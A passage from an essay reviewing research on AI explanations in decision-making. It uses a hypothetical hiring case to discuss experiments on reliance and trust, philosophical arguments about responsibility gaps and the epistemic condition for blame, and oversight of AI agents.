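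Learning the outcomes did not help much either. It improved accuracy significantly in only one of the two experiments, and it led people to overreact. The share of revisions that went beyond the AI's own estimate rose from 8.5 to 21.3 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2 to 6.6 per cent. People were especially likely to go against the AI after following it and finding that their first estimate had been better. A hiring manager who remembers one bad recommendation might also go against the AI.

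### Interval counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation usually describes one changed case, but an interval counterfactual gives a range for each input. For example, it might show that the AI's estimate for a house would have been 50,000 lower if the living area had been anywhere between 90 and 100 square metres. People might learn more about a model from ranges, because ranges show how the model treats a group of similar cases.

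In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people recruited online to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. Each person received either SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. The last of the experiment's three stages included houses with complete descriptions and houses with incomplete ones.

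| Houses | What participants saw first | Their task | Interval group compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Description, AI's estimate and any explanation | Estimate the price | Closer to the true price |
| 20 | Description only | Estimate the price and the AI's estimate | No significant difference on either |
| 15 | Description only | Choose whether they or the AI should estimate the price | Chose the AI more often |
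| 15 | Description with three of ten features missing | Make the same choice | No significant difference |

SHAP scores and ordinary counterfactuals made no significant difference at any stage. Intervals did better than no explanation on two measures, but there were no significant differences between the explanation groups. These results do not establish Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are superior to other explanations.

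They also treat the better price estimates in the first stage as evidence that people understood the model, but somebody can get better at estimating house prices without learning how the AI estimates them. The second stage tests understanding more directly, because participants had to predict the AI's estimate, and intervals did not help them do so.

The increase in reliance disappeared when the researchers hid some of the features. Every group then chose the AI more than half the time, including the people who had never seen an explanation, probably because they knew too little about the house to estimate its price themselves. If Herbert received an application with two pages missing, he might leave the decision to the system for the same reason, regardless of the quality of its earlier explanations.

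Where the effect did appear, its size is hard to judge. In the statistical model, the odds of choosing the AI were about 54 times higher in the interval group for otherwise similar participants. An estimate that extreme may mean many people made the same choice almost every time, so it is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

The added reliance may well have helped, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But Röber and colleagues used only one model and did not vary its accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether the people who saw intervals would have relied less on a worse model, as Jacovi and colleagues require for trust to be warranted.

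### Explanations adapted to the user's trust

Language models make it easy to produce written arguments for or against any answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used such arguments to test whether the timing of an explanation matters. Lay people chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses based on written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants made a decision alone, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final decision. They learned the correct answer after each case and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

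The researchers measured reliance by whether people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Stated trust and reliance rose and fell together. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had GPT-4o write a short argument for each possible answer. Showing people the argument for the AI's answer only when their trust was low (a rating of 4 or below) led them to reject 13 to 31 per cent fewer correct answers at those moments, and their decisions became 10 to 19 per cent more accurate. When trust was high (above 8), the system instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. Each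 condition had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

Showing explanations every time worked less well. Constant arguments for the AI's answer made the doctors less accurate than they were with no explanations. Such arguments also led lay people using an AI with well-calibrated confidence scores to reject more correct answers when their trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants saw so many misleading arguments that they stopped believing them.

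In these experiments, the researchers simulated the AI by choosing right or wrong answers at random, so that it was correct in 71 per cent of cases, or 64 per cent in an overconfident version. GPT-4o wrote the arguments separately. They did not describe how the AI had reached its answer, since there was no reasoning to describe. They improved decisions by giving people something to think about, as a colleague might by arguing for an applicant she had not chosen herself.

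Participants who saw an argument for the AI's answer also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without any explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. When trust was low, no group saw the AI's answer and then had to wait without an argument to read, so part of the benefit attributed to the arguments may come from the extra time.

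In a final test, 60 lay people worked with or without adapted explanations from a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. When their trust was low, they rejected 44.4 per cent of correct answers with the explanations and 65.1 per cent without them. When their trust was high, they accepted 42.4 per cent of wrong answers with the explanations and 56.4 per cent without them. In this test the same model produced the answers and the explanations, but the researchers still did not test whether the explanations were faithful or whether anyone understood the model better.

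Herbert's company could not easily copy this method, because his software would need a measure of how much he trusts it. The researchers tried to infer trust from the results of earlier cases, but their best estimate correlated with participants' ratings at only about 0.5. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, whereas Herbert may wait years to learn whether a manager is any good.

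Explaining selectively is also risky. If the system showed its reasons only when Herbert's trust was very low, he might not learn about the deduction for April's address when his trust was moderate. Srinivasan and Thomason discuss the tension between transparency and good decisions and warn that selective transparency may not suit every setting. It is a poor fit for hiring, because people need to know about an improper consideration however much they trust the system.

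### Why the results differ

Some researchers think that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and that few check whether the reasons are good. This would explain why participants in Bansal and colleagues' study accepted more recommendations, right or wrong, when these came with explanations. It does not explain why explanations barely moved participants in Ahn and colleagues' study further towards the predictions, or why people who could read the apartment model did not follow it more closely. The impression of competence may also fade when people regularly learn that a well-explained answer was wrong.

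The effort of checking explains some of these differences better. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people less often used explanations to check the system on the logic questions, which took more effort to verify than the reviews. This account also predicts that the same explanation will have different effects when more is at stake. Raees and Papangelis observe that people have more reason to check advice on an email to their boss than on whether a tweet sounds positive. Most experiments use online participants who lose a few cents by getting a case wrong, so these experiments may underestimate how carefully people read explanations when a decision matters to them. But a busy manager who loses nothing by rejecting a good applicant may read explanations just as carelessly as those participants.

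Fok and Weld make a stronger claim in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations help a person and an AI system together decide better than either could alone only when the explanations make the system's answer easier to verify. For example, a marked path through a maze makes the solution easier to check. But if a system predicts whether a couple will meet again, a bar chart showing that shared interests mattered to the prediction still gives the reader no way to tell whether it is right.

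The two accounts predict different results when the stakes are high. If the main obstacle is the effort of using an explanation, paying people more for correct answers should make even a demanding explanation useful. If the explanation contains nothing that bears on whether the answer is correct, extra pay will only make people study it longer. An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by varying the payment and the kind of explanation independently.

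Srinivasan and Thomason's results challenge a strict reading of Fok and Weld. A short argument for a diagnosis does not prove it, but the doctors who saw one at the right moment still made better decisions. Defenders of Fok and Weld could reply that the doctors checked the argument against their own medical knowledge. That is plausible, but if an argument can make an answer verifiable just by reminding people of something relevant, Fok and Weld's claim becomes hard to test.

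These experiments give little reason to expect that explanations would help Herbert pick better managers, since an explanation of April's score cannot show how she would do in the job. But an attribution that lists her address does let him check, in seconds, whether the system used a consideration he regards as improper.

### Whether understanding was the link

Explanations are supposed to help people rely on a system more sensibly by helping them understand it. Few of these studies tested the role of understanding. Bansal and colleagues deliberately measured only final decisions, reasoning that how well people predict a model's output can be a misleading guide to how well they decide with its help. Ahn and colleagues asked participants whether the information was easy to understand. Nobody reported difficulty, but people can misjudge their own understanding.

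Only the experiments on apartments and Dutch houses tested understanding directly, by asking people to predict the model's output. People shown the two-feature formula understood the apartment model better, but they did not follow it more closely and were worse at noticing its mistakes. People shown interval counterfactuals relied more on the Dutch house model but were no better at predicting its output.

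Both studies tested only one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, so their results do not refute the assumption. To catch the mistake about the three-bathroom apartment, participants had to assess the prediction by noticing that the formula ignored how unusual the layout was. Someone can calculate a model's output correctly without noticing this. To test the assumption properly, researchers would have to measure whether each participant can recognise when the model's reasoning doesn't fit a case, then check whether those who can are also the ones who reject its wrong answers and keep its right ones.

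## Why a responsible decision-maker needs an explanation

Explanations might matter even if they do not help Herbert pick better managers. If he follows the system and turns April down because of her address, she may want to blame him. Whether that would be fair depends partly on what he could have known. Baum and colleagues argue that without an explanation he often could not have known enough.

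### Senses of responsibility

A person is responsible for a decision, in the sense used here, if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Baum and colleagues follow a tradition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who linked responsibility to emotions such as resentment and gratitude. If Herbert rejected April because she is a Black woman, it would be fitting for her to resent him. If a fire destroyed her application, she would have nobody to resent, however much she lost.

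People can cause harm without deserving blame. For example, if someone turns on a light and electrocutes her neighbour through a combination of circumstances that nobody could have foreseen, she is not to blame.

Answerability is weaker than blameworthiness. A person is answerable for a decision if she can give her reasons for it and it is fitting for others to judge her by them. Legal liability differs from both, because a legislature can impose it on people who did nothing wrong. For example, the law may require a car's registered keeper to pay for damage the car causes, whoever was at fault. A court could likewise order Herbert's company to compensate April even if nobody who works there deserves blame.

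Responsibility can also be direct or indirect. Herbert is directly responsible for a decision he makes knowing what he is doing. He is indirectly responsible for a result if an earlier fault of his led to it. For example, if he skipped training the company offered on biased hiring systems, he might be to blame for a biased rejection he did not recognise, because he should have been able to recognise it.

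### Responsibility gaps

If a person burns down his house with a candle, it is his own fault, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explains the difference in terms of control. The user knows from written or implied instructions how a product will behave, so he controls it as long as it behaves that way. When it doesn't, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

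A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The building's users did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Nor is the lift defective, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over it to be blamed.

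If a developer wrote the deduction for area P into the toy rule, there is no such gap, because she could have worked out whom it would affect. The case is harder if a neural network learned a similar deduction from the company's past hiring decisions, without anyone choosing it. From here on, suppose that Herbert's system learned to penalise April's address this way.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the usual account of responsibility gaps is too narrow. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to what these organisations do. Blame is also only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

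| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for a wrong | Nobody could have predicted that the system would penalise April's address |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | April asks Herbert why he turned her down, and he does not know |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to justify their decisions to the public | A government office buys its hiring system from a firm that keeps the workings secret |
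| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | The developers think that fairness is somebody else's job |

Baum and colleagues are concerned with the first of these, although they call it an accountability gap. An explanation most obviously helps with moral accountability, because it gives Herbert something to tell April. It would help much less with developers who see no duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "technical solutionism", the belief that better AI techniques alone, including explainable AI, can close all four gaps.

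### The argument in outline

Baum and colleagues' first argument connects blame to explanations in six steps:

1. When a high-stakes decision made with an AI system wrongs somebody, there should be a person who is responsible for it.
2. The people who developed or bought the system often could not have foreseen that particular wrong, so they are often not responsible for it, even indirectly.
3. Therefore, a human in the loop, who makes the decision herself, is often needed.
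4. She is directly responsible for what she does only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant description.
5. Without an explanation of the system's recommendation, she often is not in that position.
6. Therefore, she often needs an explanation.

The word "often" allows for exceptions. Baum and colleagues accept that some decisions, such as film recommendations, matter too little to justify the effort. Others, such as a self-driving car's response to an emergency, leave no time for anyone to read an explanation. If automated cars proved clearly safer than human drivers, it might be right to use them even though a responsibility gap would remain. The paper claims that an informed human in the loop is one good way to secure responsibility, and sometimes the best or the only way.

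### Whether anyone has to be to blame

There are two reasons to want someone to be responsible for a decision. The first is that Herbert will take more care over his decisions if others can fittingly blame him for them. The second is justice. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, her position is morally the same as Berta's. But people designed, bought and used the system that excluded April, and intuitively she should be able to demand that one of them admit the wrong and apologise.

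Some philosophers think society can tolerate such gaps. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, Simpson and Müller point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would accept gaps in blame for AI systems on similar terms, provided the risk to each person is as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. But engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with an AI system.

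Peter Königs likewise holds that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but that these need not be a problem. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) replies that this makes no more sense than speaking of calamities that bother nobody, because anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" cannot be indifferent to a responsibility gap. The reply may be right about the words, but Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that some wrongs have no culprit and that this is no great loss. That would still leave open whether April has lost something she was entitled to.

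John Danaher would even welcome some responsibility gaps. People often face tragic choices, in which important moral considerations conflict and they do wrong in some respect whatever they choose. If a machine made some of these choices, it could spare people part of the psychological and moral burden. That might be a reason to let a system decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. But Herbert faces no tragic choice when he considers April's address, so this is hardly a reason to let a system decide whom to interview.

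Another suggestion is that institutions could answer for their systems. The company could admit what happened, explain it, compensate April and repair the system without finding an employee to blame. Its managers could also voluntarily accept some responsibility for a harm that was not their fault. Baum and colleagues argue that having somebody who is merely answerable would not be enough for April, because a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent somebody and call for sanctions. They admit that this is debatable.

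April might well prefer compensation and a repaired system to an apology from Herbert, but the company needs some reason to offer them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people to take less care when they can legitimately avoid blame, and an institution has less reason to look for its mistakes when all its members are blameless. The first premise is therefore plausible as a claim about what is desirable, but it doesn't show that an AI system is always unacceptable when no one is responsible for it.

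### Whether developers and buyers could have known

Herbert's knowledge would matter less if the people who built or bought the system could take the blame, but Baum and colleagues doubt that they often can. This is partly because of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find out who is responsible, and perhaps nobody is. In the toy rule, for example, April would have received an invitation if the threshold had been 40 instead of 50, or if the system had made no deduction for her address. The people responsible for the system and the manager who set the threshold can each say that their own contribution alone would not have excluded her.

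Developers may also be unable to foresee the output. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when an applicant has an unusual combination of features, as April might. Training data often omit protected attributes, so developers cannot easily check how the system treats each group. Good average performance can also hide the bad treatment of a few people. The system may even be the least biased one anybody could have built. If so, its developers did their best, and it would be wrong to blame them for the remaining errors.

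Critics think that this excuses people too easily. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Others find many responsible people where Matthias finds none. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to base human responsibility on the fact that no machine acts until a person has activated it. He imagines an automated car factory that starts when an operator presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they only executed a program. But he concedes that it may be too much to hold the operator wholly responsible, since she could neither foresee nor control the change. Pressing the button started the chain of events, but that alone doesn't mean she deserves blame for the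 result.

A better objection is that people can be to blame for harm without foreseeing exactly whom they would hurt. Somebody who speeds past a school does not know which child he might hit, but he is to blame if he hits one. Similarly, the company did not have to foresee April's rejection to know that a system trained on its past decisions might treat Black applicants unfairly. Testing for this has also become easier. As in the hiring experiments described earlier, researchers can change the names on applications and see whether the decisions change, even when the training data do not record race. A company that skipped such tests today could hardly claim that the bias was unforeseeable.

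The second premise is therefore weak when the bias is of a well-known kind. It is stronger when a company chose carefully and tested thoroughly but still wronged somebody, because a person who looks at each recommendation may then be the only one who could be blamed.

Such a person is not always available. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would be pointless, because a place with experts would not need the system. Hiring is an easier case, since the company already employs Herbert, who is competent to choose managers without help.

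### What Herbert has to be able to know

Philosophers call the fourth premise the epistemic condition on responsibility. It relies on the idea that one action can have several true descriptions. With one movement of her hand, the woman at the light switch flicked a switch, turned on a light and electrocuted her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light because she could have known she was doing it, but she is not responsible for electrocuting her neighbour because she could not have known about that.

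In the first version of Herbert's case, a watchdog has accredited the system, and Herbert justifiably believes that it is unbiased and follows its recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. According to Baum and colleagues, he is therefore responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination, which is what April has reason to resent.

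If an explanation showed Herbert that the system had counted the applicant's address against her, he could recognise the neighbourhood as mostly Black. If it included her college, he might realise that it was historically Black. He could then check how the system had rated otherwise similar applicants. None of this would make him certain, but he would be in a position to know that following the recommendation might well be discriminatory. If Herbert had no idea that AI systems can discriminate, the explanation might not make him suspicious. Baum and colleagues suggest that somebody else might then be indirectly responsible for failing to prepare him for his job.

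Herbert cannot escape blame by leaving the explanation unopened, since the condition requires only that he be in a position to know. The company could more easily protect its managers from blame by buying a system that gives no explanations. If it did so for that reason, the company itself would deserve blame, but April would have trouble proving the motive.

The argument also holds only if the explanation is faithful. Suppose a language model writes that April's experience falls slightly short, when her address made the difference. Herbert has a better excuse than he would with no explanation, because he looked for the system's reasons and found nothing wrong with the one it gave. An unfaithful explanation can therefore widen the gap in responsibility that it was supposed to close.

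It is less clear that Herbert needs an explanation specifically. The epistemic condition requires access to what affected the result, and he could also get this by re-entering April's application with a different address. But he would have to think of testing the address, and with an explanation that lists it, he wouldn't have to search for that factor himself.

Someone might also object that Herbert is to blame for using an opaque system at all. A driver with a fogged windscreen may not see the cyclist he hits, but people still blame him for driving when he couldn't see. In the first version of the case, Baum and colleagues rule this out by supposing that Herbert has good reason to think the system is unbiased. In the second version, he knows that systems of this kind can have hidden bugs or biases. If he follows the system anyway, he knows at least one troubling thing about his action,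 that it risks discrimination.

A defender of the argument could answer that taking a known risk is wrong only if the risk is unreasonable. Herbert's employer requires him to use the system, an independent body has approved it, and his own unaided judgement may be biased too. This seems a good excuse for Herbert, but a much worse one for the executive who chose an opaque system when an equally good one with explanations was for sale. Even if the objection succeeds, it gives people like Herbert another reason to want explanations, because they can't defend themselves by saying that the system gave none.

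### When Herbert and the system disagree

The second argument starts from the version in which Herbert puts April in his top three and the system does not. His reasons are good but not conclusive, and without an explanation he cannot tell whether the system is biased or has detected something he missed.

Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. Herbert wants to find the best manager, but he cannot tell whether keeping April on the list serves that aim. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring somebody unsuitable, he could not tell whether excluding her would do that. A person who cannot tell which choice would serve any given aim has an especially serious lack of knowledge about what he is doing. Herbert doesn't know whether he would wrong April by following the system or harm his company by overruling it.

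Anyone who wants a human in the loop without explanations therefore faces a dilemma. When Herbert and the system agree, or when his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation changes nothing, so the system is pointless. When they disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but it also takes away his responsibility for that decision.

Agreement between Herbert and the system can be informative, so the first half of the dilemma is overstated. Suppose Herbert is right about 70 per cent of applicants and the system about 80 per cent, each gives a yes or no, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 56 per cent of cases and both wrong in 6 per cent, so when they agree they are right about 90 per cent of the time. Herbert could safely spend less time on those applicants. In practice the benefit would be smaller, since a system trained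 on the company's past decisions may share his mistakes.

The same numbers are also relevant to the second half. The system is right and Herbert wrong in 24 per cent of all cases, and Herbert is right and the system wrong in 14 per cent, so the system is right in about 63 per cent of their disagreements. If Herbert knew this, following the system would not be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help, but reply that the person and the system may have equally good records, in which case each would be right in half of their disagreements, and that it can be difficult to establish any record in hiring.

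Herbert can learn from a record who is more likely to be right about April's ability, and that may be enough to make his trust in the system reasonable. But he would still not know whether he was discriminating against her, which is what matters most to April about his action.

Herbert can also have good grounds for a choice without settling who is right. An extra interview might take half a day, while a wrongful rejection could lose the company an excellent manager and treat April unfairly. If he can add a fourth name to the shortlist, he has a good reason to do so. This option is not available at the final stage, when he has to choose one person for the post. If the possible mistakes are then about equally bad, the argument from disagreement applies fully.

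### Two kinds of disagreement

To resolve the disagreement on better grounds, Herbert must find its source. Baum and colleagues distinguish two sources. In a disagreement of fact, he and the system have different information or differ in how certain they are of it. For example, the system may have missed a job April held abroad and counted six years of experience, while Herbert counts eight. Under the toy rule, this would lower her score from 42 to 34. He can settle this by rechecking her application.

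In a disagreement of relation, Herbert and the system have the same information but give it different roles or weights. Both have the information that April lives in area P, but only the system counts this against her. One fact can also strengthen, weaken or cancel the weight of another, and Baum and colleagues call a fact that cancels another a disabler. The pattern that Herbert missed is also a disagreement of relation. Good grades, a foreign language and work abroad each favour April when he considers them separately, but the system treats the combination as a reason against her because people with that combination tend to leave.

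A reason explanation would show Herbert which of these is at issue if it also states which considerations changed the weight of others. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, the facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations that somebody acted on. Someone who eats spinach because she thinks it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, even though what she thinks is false. An explanation of a hiring system has to give the system's motivating reasons, or whatever plays that role in it, so that Herbert can check whether they are also good reasons.

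Counterfactual explanations are less suited to this. Baum and colleagues imagine that Yale admitted April after her mother bribed the school, and that both Herbert and the system know this. The system no longer counts her place at Yale in her favour, and it counts the bribe against her because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who in this version has low moral standards, agrees that her place at Yale is worthless as evidence. But he sees the bribe as a reason to hire her, because a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company.

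Now suppose Herbert reads that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. He cannot tell whether the system used the bribe in the way he accepts, the way he rejects, or both. For illustration, suppose April gets 30 points for Yale and 30 for her other merits, and needs 50 to be recommended. Without the bribe, she would have 60.

| What the bribe does | Other merits | Yale | Bribe | Score |
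|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the credit for Yale | +30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Counts against April | +30 | +30 | −30 | 30 |
| Does both | +30 | 0 | −10 | 20 |

The counterfactual is true in all three cases. In the first, Herbert agrees with what the system did and only wants to add the value of her family's connections. In the second, he disagrees with both the deduction and the credit for Yale, and would remove them.

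Herbert could learn more from additional counterfactuals. If he asked what April would have scored if her mother had paid the bribe but April had gone to a university that earns no points, the answers would be 30, 0 and 20. Baum and colleagues rightly say only that counterfactuals leave him with extra work. A reason explanation would give him the answer directly, whereas with counterfactuals he has to know which questions to ask. He also needs to see the scores, because April falls short of 50 in every case and a plain yes or no would not help.

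Once Herbert knows the system's reasons, he may decide that it overlooks the value of good connections, or that the post should go to somebody who got into university honestly. On this account, he is responsible either way. The explanation does not have to make him choose well, since others can blame a person who knowingly makes a bad decision.

Knowing the system's reasons shows Herbert what the dispute is about, even when it doesn't settle the disagreement. If the explanation is that people with April's strengths soon leave, he still needs evidence that this is true, but he can now ask for the figures. He also has to decide how much it would matter if she stayed only three years. The explanation helps make him answerable to April too, because he can better answer her if she asks why he turned her down.

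### What stands in the way of reason explanations

Baum and colleagues see three obstacles to producing such explanations. A neural network may not do anything like weighing reasons. It might have learned to sort applications much as people learn to ride a bicycle, without representing why one application is better than another. If it does weigh reasons, the process may be spread over so many artificial neurons that nobody can find it. Even if somebody found it, it might be too complicated for people to understand, or it might depend on concepts that have no human equivalent.

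"Understanding AI explanations: reasonable trust, responsibility and the detection of bias" argues that an explanation can simplify how a system works and still be useful, since the reasons people give for their own actions also simplify a much more complex process in the brain. Researchers could build a stand-in model, as LIME does, but choose one whose reasons people can state. LIME only highlights influential inputs and does not show what role each one played. If the original system has no reasoning process, people could still interpret its behaviour from outside, since its outputs depend systematically on its inputs.

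Zerilli defends this idea on philosophical grounds in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. He distinguishes three degrees of access to a system. A person can take in a small model, such as the toy rule, all at once. She can inspect a long list of rules piece by piece, even if she cannot keep all of it in mind. She can in principle follow every calculation in a deep neural network, but would not learn from this what any part contributes to the decision.

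People face a similar problem with one another and solve it by talking about beliefs and desires. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this approach the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, whether or not it really wants anything. Judges and officials also explain their decisions in these terms. A judge might say that an offender received a lenient sentence because she believed he was remorseful, and nobody expects her to describe the brain activity behind that belief. Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it also tracks how the system behaves.

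That last condition is the most important. "The system rejected April because it took her to be short of experience" has the right form, but it does not track the system, because under the toy rule a change of address alone would have got her an invitation. Anyone applying Zerilli's standard therefore still has to test explanations against the system's behaviour. Human explanations are also a questionable model for hiring, since a manager may sincerely give acceptable reasons for a decision that prejudice has influenced.

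One practical problem is that a system may use thousands of inputs, but a busy manager can read about only a few. Which ones he needs depends on his aims and what he already knows, so Baum and colleagues expect that he will have to be able to ask for more detail. The address might contribute little to the average score and still be the one input he must see, so a method that lists only the largest contributions could leave out the description under which his decision is wrong.

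### Systems that act without waiting for approval

Herbert's system makes a recommendation and waits for Herbert to decide. Newer AI agents carry out many steps on their own, so it is harder to say at which steps a person should receive an explanation. An agent that screens applications, answers questions and sends out rejections might make hundreds of small decisions a day. If Herbert had to approve each one, there would be little point in using the agent.

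Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals can meet four conditions for legitimacy. Only those who contributed to an outcome can be responsible for it, and nobody's responsibility can exceed what they could predict. At least one agent must have a substantial share for every type of outcome, and the shares must add up to 100 per cent. The second condition caps each share, so if the caps add up to less than 100 per cent, some of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone.

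According to the theorem, this conflict is unavoidable once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence one another in a loop. Autonomy depends on how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and on how far it forms its beliefs independently of hers. More transparency or oversight does not help unless it also reduces the agents' autonomy. The result would limit what explanations can do for responsibility, but it holds only under the theorem's conditions, and the demand that responsibility always add up to a whole is doubtful. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their predictions on 3,000 artificial groups, which tests the mathematics but not whether real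 organisations fit the model.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), one of whom helped make the original argument, propose a different arrangement for such agents, in which people do much of their overseeing before the agent acts. The person in charge sets rules and values, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and consult her. Afterwards she inspects its records and the justifications it produced, and improves the rules. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's letters, declining minor requests and passing on anything sensitive.

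Herbert could instruct a hiring agent to ignore addresses and to refer every applicant within ten points of the threshold to him. The agent would then refer April, who has 42 points. If the agent found some other proxy for race and rejected an applicant with 35 points, Herbert would not have known about that decision when the agent made it, so he would not meet the epistemic condition for direct blame.

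Baum, Kiener and colleagues hold that Herbert would still have to answer for it. What they call strict moral answerability applies whether or not the person was at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions beforehand. The applicant would know that she could demand an account from Herbert, but she could not resent him as somebody who had knowingly wronged her. In 2022, Baum and colleagues had argued that a victim of discrimination should have more than this. With agents of this kind, she may have to accept less, unless the records show that Herbert ignored a warning or set careless rules.

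Under this arrangement, the explanation comes too late for Herbert to change the decision about this applicant, but he can use it to see what to correct before the agent considers the next one. Once he has read in the records that the agent relied on a proxy, he can know what it will do if he leaves the rules as they are, and he can no longer plead ignorance.

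## Blame, oversight and the legal right to an explanation

People do not always feel or receive the blame they deserve. The way Herbert's software presents its recommendations may change how responsible he feels for rejecting April, and other people may blame him for faults he had little chance to notice.

### How responsible overseers feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather. Each video then stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It always left the correct action available, except on the last flight, when every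 action led to a crash.

People with only one available action made better decisions than the others but felt less responsible for a crash. They also felt they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. Having six options instead of two did not significantly affect people's accuracy or how responsible they felt.

Participants answered these questions after all ten flights. Those with more than one option had made more mistakes by then, so they may have felt more responsible partly because they had more to regret. The paper's abstract reports that the restriction did not change how responsible people held the AI, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

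The experiment did not vary explanations, but it is relevant to how a company sets up Herbert's job. If his software lets him only approve or reject a finished shortlist, he may feel that the decision is not really his. The company could make him feel more responsible by adding a second list that no sensible manager would choose, but this would give him no more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and think they should not count as human oversight under the EU's AI Act. Even the option to reject everything can be a pseudo-choice. Their participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

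### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can play a similar part. When a complex system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, though she had little control over what it did, and this protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Amid many alarms and error messages, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps still supplying it. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

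Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures", though it also found systemic problems. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite knowing about problems with a clogged pipe.

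A responsibility gap exists when nobody deserves the blame for a wrong, whereas a moral crumple zone exists when somebody gets more blame than she deserves. A gap may lead to a crumple zone, because people who want a culprit and cannot find one may blame whoever was closest.

An explanation can make this worse if nobody has time to understand it. Suppose Herbert has three hours to review sixty applications, and each explanation takes five minutes to read. Reading them all would take five hours. The deduction for April's address is somewhere in her file, and the software has recorded that he opened the file. If she complains, the company can use this record as proof that he knew. Without the explanation, he could have said that nobody told him about the deduction.

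The epistemic condition does not support the company here, because Herbert could not have learned the reasons for all sixty recommendations in three hours. He might share the blame if he never objected to the workload, but the managers who set it had more control over what he could learn.

### Whom people blame

By showing what went wrong, explanations can also change whom outsiders blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of this effect, with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people in the United States read about Taylor, a software developer whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job. One group read no explanation, another read that she lacked the necessary experience, and the third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company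 deserved.

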